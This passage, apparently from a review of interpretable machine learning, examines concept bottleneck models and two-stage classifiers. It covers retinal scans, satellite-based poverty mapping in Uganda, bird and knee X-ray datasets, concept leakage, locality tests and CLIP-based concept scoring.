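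The second stage might also have learned to use the first stage's mistakes, since it trained on automatically produced maps. If the segmentation network tended to draw ragged edges for a certain disease, the second stage could use the raggedness as a cue, even though no tissue label describes it. The Spectralis experiment is evidence against heavy reliance on such errors, because the second stage worked well with maps from a retrained segmentation network.

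Researchers also continue to explain end-to-end OCT classifiers with heat maps. *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* (2026) screened several heat-map methods for implausible highlighting and asked ophthalmologists to rate the best three. Such ratings measure how plausible a heat map looks to clinicians, not how faithfully it reflects the classifier's computation. A clinician can check a tissue map against the scan, but only an experiment can show how a tissue-map system or an end-to-end classifier uses its input.

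It is unclear whether the tie in accuracy would hold with current networks. *A systematic review of vision and vision-language foundation models in ophthalmology* (2025) reports that large pretrained models detected 88% to 96% of retinal disease cases and correctly cleared 85% to 93% of patients without the disease. These figures cover different diseases and patients, so they can't be compared with the 5.5% error rate.

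*Automated grading and diagnosis of sacroiliitis on CT images* (2026), a study of inflammation in the joints between the spine and pelvis, reports a larger gap. Segmenting the scan first raised accuracy from 53.3% to 74.4%. But this segmentation only selects the part of the scan that the classifier examines. It removes distracting background, so the gain is not evidence that named features help.

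### Object counts and consumption in Uganda

Ayush and colleagues used a much simpler first stage, which counts objects in satellite images. The second stage predicts consumption, the average dollar value of what each person in a village or urban neighbourhood consumes per day. Since the output is an amount and not a label, this is regression, and the F1 score doesn't apply. The researchers report r², the squared correlation between predicted and surveyed consumption, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they lie on a straight line.

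This measure rewards a model for ranking villages correctly but ignores errors of scale. A model that predicted exactly half of every village's true consumption would have an r² of 1. It would correctly identify the poorest villages but greatly overstate how many fall below a fixed poverty line, such as the $1.90 a day mentioned in the study.

The survey covered 2,716 households in 320 places in 2011 and 2012. To protect privacy, the surveyors shifted each published location by up to 5 km in each direction. Ayush and colleagues therefore used images of the 10 km square around each location and divided each square into 1,156 tiles. Each pixel covers 30 cm of ground, so individual vehicles are visible.

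They had no labelled objects from Uganda, so they trained the detector on xView, a worldwide collection of satellite images with about a million labelled objects. Its ten broad categories include buildings, trucks, passenger vehicles and maritime vessels. The detector found 768,404 objects in the Ugandan images, or about 2,400 per square.

In ten Ugandan images that the researchers checked by hand, the detector found only about 50% of the buildings and 45% of the trucks. These omissions do limited harm if the detector misses the same share everywhere, because a village with twice as many trucks still gets about twice the count. They would do more harm if, for instance, trees hid more vehicles in some regions than in others.

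To test the second stage, the researchers left out one village at a time, trained on the others and predicted the missing one. They excluded any training village whose square overlapped the test village's. Boosted trees with ten object counts reached an r² of 0.539.

The main competing method came from *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* (Jean, Burke and colleagues, 2016). It first trains a network to predict the brightness of night lights from daytime images, because brightness data are plentiful and survey data are scarce. It then uses the network's unnamed internal features to predict consumption. Several of the same researchers had already applied this kind of transfer between tasks to poverty in *Transfer Learning from Deep Features for Remote Sensing and Poverty Mapping* (Xie, Jean and colleagues, 2015).

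| Second stage or model | Input | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Ten object counts | 0.539 |
| Linear regression | Ten object counts | 0.311 |
| Jean and colleagues | Features learned with the help of night lights | 0.41 |
| Small neural network | Night-light image | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | One daytime tile | 0.04 |

The 31% improvement that Ayush and colleagues report, from an r² of 0.41 to 0.539, depends on the boosted trees. With a plain weighted sum of the same ten counts, which a policymaker could check by hand, r² falls to 0.311, below the result of Jean and colleagues. The best weighted sum reaches 0.476, but it uses 60 narrower categories and weights each object by its size or by its size and the detector's confidence.

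The figure of 0.539 is also the best result from 32 combinations of features and regression methods. The researchers report the best combination and the best confidence threshold from results on the same 320 places, so the score is probably somewhat too high.

### Different images, different results

The end-to-end ResNet-18 had almost no chance of doing well in this comparison. It received only the central 300 m by 300 m tile of each square, while the object counts came from all 1,156 tiles. Since the surveyors had moved the locations by up to 5 km, the surveyed village was usually outside the central tile. The r² of 0.04 shows that one tile in the wrong place is nearly useless, but it is little evidence of how well end-to-end learning works.

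The comparison with Jean and colleagues is fairer but still uneven. They describe their images as high-resolution in their abstract, and they used only publicly available data. In *Efficient Poverty Mapping using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same team as the object-count study, Ayush, Burke and colleagues explain that the earlier benchmarks relied on lower-resolution public images. The object counts came from commercial images with 30 cm pixels. Part of the 31% gain may therefore come from sharper images, and the published results don't show how much.

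A matched test would give an end-to-end model all the 30 cm tiles for each village. With only 320 labelled places, the model might well do worse than trees given ten meaningful numbers, because bottlenecks help when labels are scarce. But it could also start from a network pretrained on other satellite images, as the object detector did.

The follow-up study tried to reduce the cost of the images. A network used free satellite images with 10 m pixels to select which parts of each square to buy at high resolution. With about 80% fewer high-resolution images, r² rose from 0.53 to 0.62. The increase is surprising because the researchers had trained the trees on counts from all the tiles, and had trained the selection network to reproduce those counts.

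Leaving out empty areas might remove some false detections. Chance is another possible explanation, since the test set held only 64 of the 320 places. At that size, a standard 95% interval around an r² of 0.53 runs from about 0.34 to 0.68. The selection network also worked better with wet-season images, and with dry-season images r² was 0.51.

### Trucks and policy

Ayush and colleagues used SHAP to find out which counts matter. For each village, SHAP calculates how much each count raises or lowers the predicted consumption relative to the average prediction. Unlike permutation importance, it shows the direction of the effect. Trucks had the largest influence, and more trucks generally meant a higher prediction. Passenger vehicles, maritime vessels and engineering vehicles came next, with similar importance.

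The researchers also set one count at a time to zero in the test data and measured r² again. It fell most when they zeroed the truck count. This confirms that the trained model relies on that count, but a model trained without it might do nearly as well, because places with many trucks also have many passenger vehicles.

Maritime vessels are an unexpected entry for Uganda, which is landlocked. They might be real boats on Lake Victoria, where fishing and trade affect local incomes, or other objects that were mislabeled, as may have happened with the "kites" in protest photographs. The detector's average precision for vessels was only 0.24 on xView's test images, and in Uganda the researchers checked only buildings and trucks.

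Even if every truck is correctly identified, a policymaker can learn more from the count about where poverty is than about how to reduce it. Ayush and colleagues suggest that places with many trucks have better roads and transport links, which help their economies grow. But trucks may also come because people there already have money to spend, or because a main road happens to cross the 10 km square. The model would make the same prediction in each case, although only the first explanation supports building more roads.

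If truck counts reliably identify the poorest villages, a government can send aid there without knowing why trucks are scarce. The researchers also mention using the model to evaluate anti-poverty programmes, which is riskier. If a programme gave every household cash, consumption could rise within weeks while the number of trucks stayed the same, and the programme would wrongly appear to have failed.

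Ayush and colleagues argue that policymakers distrust opaque predictions and would be more willing to use object counts. They acknowledge they know of no quantitative data on this and rely on their experience in several countries.

Cost is another obstacle to adoption. At $15 per square kilometre, the middle of the team's range, 30 cm images of all 240,000 square kilometres of Uganda would cost $3.6 million. In their review *Poverty Mapping*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the cost of an annual household survey in one country at $1.5 million to $2 million. Buying a fifth of the images would reduce their cost to about $0.7 million. The model would still need survey data for training, and Tan and colleagues conclude that such maps should complement conventional statistics, not replace them.

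Newer work has not shown that unnamed features are a safe alternative. *Learning Multidimensional Urban Poverty Representation with Satellite Imagery* (2025) compared several networks that turn satellite images into unnamed numerical features. More elaborate methods sometimes did worse than a network trained only to predict night lights.

*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) combines named indicators, such as vegetation and population, with 128 unnamed numbers that a network extracts from satellite images. The researchers could not establish whether the network's training data included the poverty labels of the test districts. If it did, the unnamed numbers could encode those labels, and the map would look more accurate than it is. The truck counts in Uganda avoid this risk because the detector was trained on xView, without any poverty labels.

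## Bird species and knee X-rays

The retinal system used tissue names, and the poverty maps used object counts. Koh and colleagues built concept bottlenecks for attributes and findings, such as wing colour on a bird or bone spurs on a knee X-ray. Unlike a ready-made object detector, their models can be trained so that errors in the final label change how the first stage scores the concepts. This training made the bird classifier more accurate, but it can also change what the scores mean.

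### Two collections with named concepts

The knee collection has 36,369 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which gathers records of people at risk of knee arthritis. Each X-ray is labeled with a severity grade from 0 to 3 and has its own ratings for ten concepts, which are findings such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space.

The bird dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes for features such as wing colour and beak shape. Because the original annotations were noisy, the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were annotated "black wings", all of them received that label, including those where the wings were out of view. All photographs of a species therefore have the same attribute labels, which affects how to interpret most of the later results.

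### Three ways to train the two stages

Let x be an image, c its true concepts and y its true label. As before, h scores the concepts and g predicts the label from the scores. Lc measures the error in the concepts and Ly the error in the label. For knees, both are squared errors. For birds, both are cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

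- Independent training fits each stage separately. It chooses h to minimise Lc(h(x), c) and g to minimise Ly(g(c), y), so g learns from the true concepts. On a new image, g receives predicted concepts instead.
- Sequential training fits h in the same way and then freezes it. It chooses g to minimise Ly(g(h(x)), y), so g can adapt to the mistakes that h makes.
- Joint training fits both stages at once by minimising Ly(g(h(x)), y) + λ × Lc(h(x), c).

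Each loss is a sum over all training images, and Lc also sums over the concepts. The number λ sets the weight of Lc. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an end-to-end network with one narrow layer, and as λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for knee X-rays and λ = 0.01 for bird images.

Only joint training uses the label to update h. If raising or lowering the score for "yellow wing" would improve the species prediction, training moves the score in that direction, even if the wing looks the same.

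### Accuracy against an end-to-end network

The table shows results on images the models had not seen. For knee X-rays, it lists the root mean square error (RMSE), which measures the typical error in grades and gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Model | Knee grade, RMSE | Bird species, accuracy | Knee findings, RMSE | Bird attributes, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% | 0.529 | 96.6% |
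| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% | 0.527 | 96.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% | 0.543 | 96.9% |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 82.5% | 0.680 | 90.7% |

Predicting named concepts first does not increase error on the knee task. On birds, it increases error by 6 to 7 percentage points with separate training and 2.4 points with joint training. The concept figures for the end-to-end network come from linear probes, simple models that Koh and colleagues trained afterwards to predict each concept from the network's internal numbers. The probes make almost three times as many errors on bird attributes as the bottleneck models.

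The small accuracy gap for birds may not hold against a stronger end-to-end network. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi et al., 2026) reports 91.9% accuracy on CUB for an end-to-end model and only 70.8% for a jointly trained bottleneck. Other researchers have reached more than 82% with joint training, so the bottleneck's accuracy also varies between studies.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether the concepts keep a model from relying on the background. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto one kind of background, such as a forest path, then changed the pairings for the test. The end-to-end network identified 37% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck identified 52%. Several species share each attribute, so "black wings" appears against several backgrounds during training. The test is deliberately extreme, and Koh and colleagues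 don't expect every set of concepts to offer this protection.

### Correcting a concept

A user who disagrees with a concept score can replace it and run the second stage again. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. They simulated it by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true values.

For knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten findings reduced the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections can help this much because the grade depends closely on the findings. Margeloiu and colleagues found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that a second stage given the true values of all ten has an RMSE of only 0.16. Most of the bottleneck's error therefore comes from misreading the X-ray, which a radiologist can correct.

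Interventions are more complicated for the birds. In the sequential and joint models, g receives unbounded scores, not probabilities, so a correction of "yes" has no obvious numerical value. Koh and colleagues set the score to its 95th percentile in the training data for "yes" and its 5th percentile for "no". They corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only where the body part was visible.

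Correcting several groups of attributes substantially raised the accuracy of the independent and sequential models, but not that of the joint model, which had been the most accurate bottleneck before any corrections. A joint model whose second stage received probabilities responded better to corrections, but its accuracy without them was 77.6%, compared with 80.1% for the other joint model.

A similar conflict appeared with the knee X-rays. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with λ = 0.01, which gave the findings little weight, replacing its scores with the true findings slightly increased the error. They also found that corrections helped less when g was a weighted sum than when it was a small neural network, and they could not explain why. This is awkward for interpretability because the weighted sum is easier to follow.

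The simulated user never makes a mistake. For birds, the "true" values are the majority vote for the species, so each correction strongly hints at the species. The results show how much perfect corrections can help, but not how much a birdwatcher or radiologist would improve the model.

### How a "yellow wing" score gives away the species

Leakage could explain why correct information doesn't help a joint model. Suppose two species, A and B, share every attribute on the list, including yellow wings. If the scores reflect only the attributes, g can't distinguish the species.

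Joint training can avoid the guess by giving "yellow wing" a score of 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. Both are above 0.5, so a reader sees "yellow wing: yes" in both cases, and a test of concept accuracy counts both as correct. The second stage can then apply this rule:

z = 20 × (score − 0.75)

P(species A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The classifier gives species A a probability of 95% when the attribute's score is 0.9 and 5% when the score is 0.6. It can therefore use the score to identify the species, even though knowing whether a bird has the attribute isn't enough to do so.

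The joint loss favours this solution because the total loss falls from 0.694 to 0.052. Guessing between the two species gives a label loss of 0.69 per photograph, while the 95% answer gives 0.05. The less confident score for B raises the average concept loss from 0.11 to 0.31, but with λ = 0.01 this adds only 0.002 to the total. A larger λ would not necessarily prevent leakage, because scores of 0.90 and 0.89 have nearly the same concept loss and can still separate the species if g gives the score a large enough weight.

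Espinosa Zarlenga defines this kind of leakage, called task leakage, as a score Ĉ carrying more information about the label Y than the true concept C does (I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)). In the example, the true concept carries 0 bits about the label because both species have yellow wings, while the score carries 1 bit if the species are equally common. A score can also carry information about other concepts, which is called inter-concept leakage.

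A correct intervention can now cause an error. If a user sees that B's wing is yellow and raises the score from 0.6 to 1, z becomes 5 and the model predicts A with 99% probability, because the correction erased the information that identified the species.

### One finding that predicts the whole grade

Margeloiu and colleagues tested for leakage by training knee models with only one finding each. If the score contained only the finding, it should predict the grade about as well as the true finding does. The table gives the range of RMSE across the ten findings and the result with all ten together.

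| Input to the second stage | One finding | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Scores, independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Scores, sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Scores, joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

With joint training, a single score predicts the grade almost as well as all ten together. For one finding, the error in predicting the grade is 0.44 with the model's score and 0.80 with the true value. That score must therefore carry much information about the grade beyond the finding it is named after. The researchers used λ = 1, so leakage is not limited to models that almost ignore the concepts.

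The sequential models also matched or slightly beat the true values for all ten findings. This small advantage could be legitimate, since a predicted rating of 1.5 may reflect a borderline bone spur that the radiologist had to record as 1 or 2. The advantage could also come from leakage, even though h was trained without the grade.

### Leakage from a frozen first stage

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that scores can leak without joint training. They trained the first stage on images of handwritten digits to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then froze it and trained a second stage to tell odd digits from even ones using the two scores.

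The images contained no 4s or 5s, so both true concept labels were "no" for every image. A second stage given those labels could only reach chance accuracy, 50%, but it reached 69% when given the scores instead.

This works because a score depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between "yes" and "no". Images on the same side can have different scores, which preserve some information about how the images differ. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the digits, and that direction alone can separate odd from even digits with 86% accuracy.

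A second experiment shows how a joint model can compensate for a missing concept. The data contain three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the label is "yes" if at least two are true. The model has scores for only two of them. In half of the cases, the true values of these two concepts differ and the label depends on the missing one, so predictions based only on the two true values can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. The joint model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the concepts were independent in the data.

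*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar test on artificial data whose concepts give no information about the label. A second stage that received concept scores was still highly accurate. When the researchers converted the scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts.

### Yes-or-no concepts

Researchers call a score between 0 and 1 a soft concept and a yes-or-no value a hard concept. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed giving the second stage only hard concepts. They trained it on the true lists. For a new photograph, the model draws 200 yes-or-no lists according to the predicted probabilities, classifies each list and averages the results. The probabilities still affect the average, but the second stage never sees them during training,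 so it can't learn to extract extra information from their exact values.

Ordinary hard models score each concept separately, so a random draw can include impossible combinations such as "fur" and "scales". Havasi and colleagues therefore also built an autoregressive model, which predicts the concepts one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. The table shows their results on birds, where a concept list counts as correct only if all 112 attributes are right.

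| Model | Entire concept list correct | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model comes within a percentage point of the best joint model's accuracy, and it becomes more accurate when users correct concepts. The same corrections make the soft sequential and joint models less accurate.

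Part of the gain over the soft independent model could come from differences other than the use of hard concepts. Havasi and colleagues trained the hard models for 150 or 200 passes through the photographs and the soft ones for 60. The hard models also used a small neural network as their second stage, which is harder to follow than the weighted sum in the soft models.

The autoregressive model's accuracies for the full attribute list and for the species are also suspiciously close. Every species has a fixed attribute list, so a model that recognises the species can fill in all 112 answers without detecting each attribute, and would get the list right about as often as the species. The soft independent model gets 96.6% of attributes correct. If its errors were spread at random, only about 2% of photographs would have a perfect list, but nearly half do. The errors must be concentrated in certain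 photographs, as they would be if the model usually recognised the species and sometimes mistook it for another.

### Covering the tail

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested whether a concept score depends on the part of the image that shows the concept. In this masking experiment, which Sinha and Zhang's survey describes, the researchers blacked out one region at a time and measured how much the scores changed on a scale from 0 to 1. Covering a bird's tail should change the "tail colour" score a lot and the "beak colour" score very little.

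| Images | Concept's own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial triangles and squares | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday objects (COCO) | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.113 | 0.107 |

On birds, it makes almost no difference which part is hidden. In one example, the model still predicts the tail colour after the tail is hidden, which Raman and colleagues attribute to clues from the body and head. In earlier heat maps by Margeloiu and colleagues, the map for "wing pattern" also highlighted the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. The masking test is stronger evidence because it changes the image and measures the result. A black patch can itself disturb a network, but that would affect both columns.

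More complex models did no better on birds. A concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector instead of a single score. Hiding the relevant part of the bird changed its output by 0.035, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.034.

Raman and colleagues also explain mathematically how a model can predict a concept without detecting it in the image. Suppose the model predicts several other attributes perfectly, and s different facts about them each imply the colour of the tail with at least 95% certainty. If the facts are independent and each holds for at least 30% of birds, the model can predict tail colour with an error of at most 0.05 + 0.7^s, where 0.7^s is the maximum chance that none of the facts applies. With ten such facts, the error is at most about 8%, even if the tail is never visible.

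A concept's score can depend on the wrong part of the image even when attributes are uncorrelated. In the artificial images, the shape on the left was unrelated to the shape on the right, so neither helped predict the other. The table suggests that the network mostly relied on the correct region for each shape. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging changes outside a shape's own region, they could move its score by the full range, from 0 to 1. Deeper networks were more vulnerable to these changes. Training on more varied combinations of concepts made the scores more stable, but CUB has at most 200 combinations, one for each species.

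### What is visible in each photograph

Poor locality is a different problem from leakage through the decimals of concept scores, and rounding the scores does not fix it. If a bird's wings are hidden, the model can infer the species from its head and give "yellow wing" a high score, which still rounds to "yes".

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured how much the species-wide lists encourage this. They compared the lists with the original annotations, in which one online worker described what was visible in each photograph. The two agree on only about 82% of attributes, so a model that matched the worker's annotations exactly would score about 82% on the usual test. The bottlenecks of Koh and colleagues score about 97%, which they could reach only by predicting attributes typical of the species, whether or not they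 are visible.

The researchers then trained classifiers on the original annotations alone. The best one identified the species in 37.5% of photographs, compared with the 70% or more that concept bottlenecks usually report. A bottleneck that used only the named attributes could exceed 37.5%, because the workers made mistakes and a score can express degrees of yellow that a yes-or-no annotation can't. But the gap is too large for the named attributes to fully explain the accuracy.

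To find the source of the extra accuracy, Saralajew and colleagues restricted the network so that it computed each score from a small patch of the photograph. The accuracy of a separate classifier that identified the species from these scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the original annotations support. Most of the additional information had therefore come from combining evidence across the image. The restricted scores were still unreliable, because the model often used a patch of the head to score attributes of the body, wings and tail.

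These results help settle a disagreement about hard concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that hard concepts can't leak by definition, since they are trained without the label and the second stage receives only yes-or-no values. Saralajew and colleagues object that a list of hard concepts can still identify the species. Whether hard concepts leak depends on what counts as the true concept. Suppose half of all species have yellow wings, and what is visible matches the species-wide answer in 82% of photographs. The species-wide concept then carries 1 bit about the species, as does a hard score that reproduces it, while the visible concept carries only 0.32 bits. The hard score therefore leaks relative to what a person can see in the photograph, but not relative to the species-wide list.

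### Penalties for extra information

Other researchers have tried to limit the information a score can contain. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual training requires only that each score predict its concept. The score can therefore contain other information too, in principle even the entire image.

The remedy adds a penalty for any part of a score that the concept can't predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". Species A and B both have yellow wings, so training pulls both their scores towards +3, and any difference between them increases the loss. The method also adds random noise to the scores, which makes it hard to encode information in small differences. Interventions are also simpler, because "yes"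 has a defined value that doesn't have to be taken from a percentile of the training data.

Galliamov and colleagues instead penalise the total information that the concept scores carry about the image, while rewarding information about the label. They report less leakage and more effective interventions. On birds, the soft joint model's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, and a hard independent model's rose from 64.4% to 69.1%. The hard independent model became slightly less accurate on a collection of animal photographs, although they describe the improvement as consistent. The best bottleneck on birds reached 77.8%, 14 points below their end-to-end model.

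Neither penalty guarantees that a score is based on the right part of the image. If the training list gives every member of a species yellow wings, a score of exactly +3 satisfies the first method even when the evidence came from the beak. Correcting this would require training labels that describe each photograph.

The survey by Sinha and Zhang compares ten designs on six criteria, and none meets all of them. The criteria include protection against leakage, sensible behaviour when part of an image is hidden and resistance to deliberate manipulation. The survey also describes attacks that alter an image so that a concept disappears from the list while the predicted label stays the same, so a user who checked only the label would not notice. The survey wrongly credits Mahinpei and colleagues with finding more leakage in hard concepts than in soft ones, whereas they attribute leakage to the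 flexibility of soft scores.

### Whether to remove all leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal when the concept list is incomplete. If the list for an animal classifier omits "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. On CUB, models that limit leakage lose more accuracy as the list gets shorter. On this view, some leakage is benign if the model stays accurate and still responds correctly when users supply the true concepts. To encourage this, training should also penalise wrong labels after all the concepts have been corrected. In the wing example, the model would then be penalised for switching to species A when a user confirms B's yellow wing.

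This aim is reasonable for a tool that people use to improve predictions, but less convincing for one meant to explain them. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That is true if the question is why the animal is a reptile. But if a prediction depends only on hard concepts, a user can see everything the second stage used and repeat the calculation. With benign leakage, the user can't tell how much of the prediction came from the listed concepts.

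A low leakage score also doesn't show that a model bases its predictions on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on a measure of task leakage that is zero when the concept scores carry no information beyond the true concepts. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and a concept embedding model 0.098. An energy-based design scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Each figure comes from a single training run.

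### What carries over to object detectors

In Koh and colleagues' terms, the protest classifier was trained sequentially. Its segmenters were fixed, so training the classifier could not produce the kind of code that joint training produced in the wing example.

But the digit experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues also used a frozen first stage, and its scores still contained information beyond the concepts they were named for. A detector's confidence in "flag" might be 0.95 for a large flag in sunlight and 0.4 for a distant one at dusk, and a second stage that receives this score could use it to infer the time of day. The protest classifier discarded confidence scores after applying its threshold. The best weighted sum for the Ugandan poverty maps used them for some objects, and the scene-based privacy classifier used only scores.

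Areas can carry unnamed information too. The share of a photograph that people cover depends on the size of the crowd and on where the photographer stood. The boosted trees in the protest study scored slightly higher with areas than with yes-or-no entries. Some of that gain may come from crowd size and some from the habits of photographers.

Hard entries remove the decimals but keep the detector's systematic errors. If the detector mistook flags for kites in the protest photographs, for example, the second stage could still use "kite" as evidence of a protest. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about simple images such as digits. The protest classifier had 1,203 entries, though its photographs are far more varied than digits.

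Training the second stage independently, on object lists made by people, would prevent it from learning these errors, but listing the objects in thousands of photographs would be expensive. A cheaper check is to have people list the objects in a small test sample and give those lists to the trained second stage. If accuracy falls, the second stage was probably relying on quirks of the detector. The retinal system passed a related test when its second stage worked with maps from a retrained segmentation network.

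Detectors also need a locality test. A box around a flag shows where the detector places the object, but not which pixels led to the label. Saralajew and colleagues note that the features of standard image networks can draw on most or all of the picture, so a detector built on one might label a piece of cloth a flag partly because a crowd surrounds it. The closest evidence comes from Raman and colleagues' test on COCO photographs, where hiding an object changed its score only about one and a half times as much as hiding something else. Their model scored ten kinds of object from the whole image and drew no boxes, so a detector might do better. The same masks could be used to test one. Covering the flag should remove "flag" from the detector's list, while covering the crowd should not.

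## Everyday photographs: concepts scored on the whole image and on each object

Koh and colleagues' concept bottlenecks for birds and knees needed people to label the concepts in the training images. Many newer systems skip the labeling. They use a network that already connects pictures with words to score how well each word fits a photograph, then train the classifier on the scores. This makes concept bottlenecks practical for ordinary photographs of streets, kitchens and pets. It also removes a way to check that each score measures the concept it is named after, because nobody has recorded which concepts each picture shows. Some of these systems classify well even when their concepts are wrong or meaningless.

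### Scoring words against a photograph

The network is usually CLIP, which PrivLEX used to score kinds of personal data in photographs. One of CLIP's two parts turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. Training on captioned pictures adjusted both parts until each picture's vector was more similar to its own caption's vector than to those of other captions. The usual measure of similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

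To build a concept bottleneck from CLIP, a designer can write a list of words, compute the similarity between a photograph and each word, and train a linear layer that computes a weighted sum of these similarities for each label. LaBo, a 2023 system, works this way but uses a language model to write the list. The scores are hard to interpret because every word on the list gets one, and words with related meanings get similar scores. For example, a photograph of a dog scores high for "dog", "puppy", "labrador" and "pet".

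### A photograph as a short sum of words

SpLiCE produces a much shorter list. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rewrite the vector of a photograph as a weighted sum of a few word vectors. Let z be the photograph's vector, C a table with one word vector in each column, and w the list of weights, one per word. SpLiCE looks for the w that solves this problem:

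minimise ‖w‖₀ subject to w ≥ 0 and cos(z, Cw) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ‖w‖₀ is the number of words with a non-zero weight, and ε limits how far the sum may differ from the photograph's vector. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because most words, such as "tiger", have no meaningful opposite.

Counting non-zero weights makes the problem hard to solve exactly, so in practice SpLiCE penalises the total size of the weights instead. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives this version:

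minimise ‖z − Cw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the photograph's vector and the weighted sum of the word vectors. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute weights, so a larger λ gives a shorter list of words. In an invented example, λ is 0.2, the vectors for "dog" and "puppy" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs of word vectors are at right angles.

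| Word | Similarity to the photograph | SpLiCE weight |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Puppy | 0.48 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Frisbee | 0.10 | 0 |

"Grass" scores its similarity minus half of λ, and the same deduction reduces "frisbee" to zero. "Puppy" also scores zero despite its high similarity, because that similarity comes entirely from its resemblance to "dog" (0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48). The list is now readable, but a zero no longer means that the thing is absent. In another photograph, "puppy" might have a positive score and "dog" a zero, so a classifier that detects dogs must learn to use every word that could replace "dog".

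The vocabulary contains the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large collection of web captions, after near-duplicates are removed. Bhalla and colleagues recommend settings that leave about 10 to 30 words per photograph. They also first shift the image and word vectors to a common centre, because CLIP places pictures and texts in different regions of its vector space.

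The method assumes that the vector for a combination of concepts is close to a weighted sum of the vectors for each concept. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank canvas and tried to rebuild the canvas's vector from the vectors of the two pictures. With pictures from ImageNet, the best weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a simple average. The rebuilt vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.76 to the real one, so addition is a reasonable approximation but leaves out a good deal.

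SpLiCE's own sums also differ noticeably from the original vectors, but they classify almost as accurately when each picture is labelled with the closest class name. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SpLiCE keeps the meaning of a picture and drops the rest. The lists can be informative. In CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures, the lists showed that "woman" often occurred with "swimwear", which a classifier could pick up as a false cue. But experiments with nonsense words show that good accuracy after the rewriting is weak evidence that the words are right.

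### High accuracy with random words

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts in a common type of bottleneck with 2,500 random strings such as "hboxpfschan". The classifier still correctly labelled more than 85% of the photographs in ImageNet100, a collection with 100 kinds of object. It did equally well with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law.

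This is possible because both stages of the classifier are linear. If v is the list of numbers that represents a picture, the first stage computes the concept scores W₁v and the second computes the label scores W₂W₁v. The product W₂W₁ is a single table of weights, so the whole system is equivalent to one linear classifier on the picture's unnamed numbers. Suppose a picture has just two numbers, a and b, and the right label depends on a alone. If the score for "jurist" is a + b and the score for "record" is a − b, the second stage can recover a by adding half of each score, whatever the scores are called. With thousands of concepts and only a few hundred or thousand underlying numbers, almost any list of words allows this.

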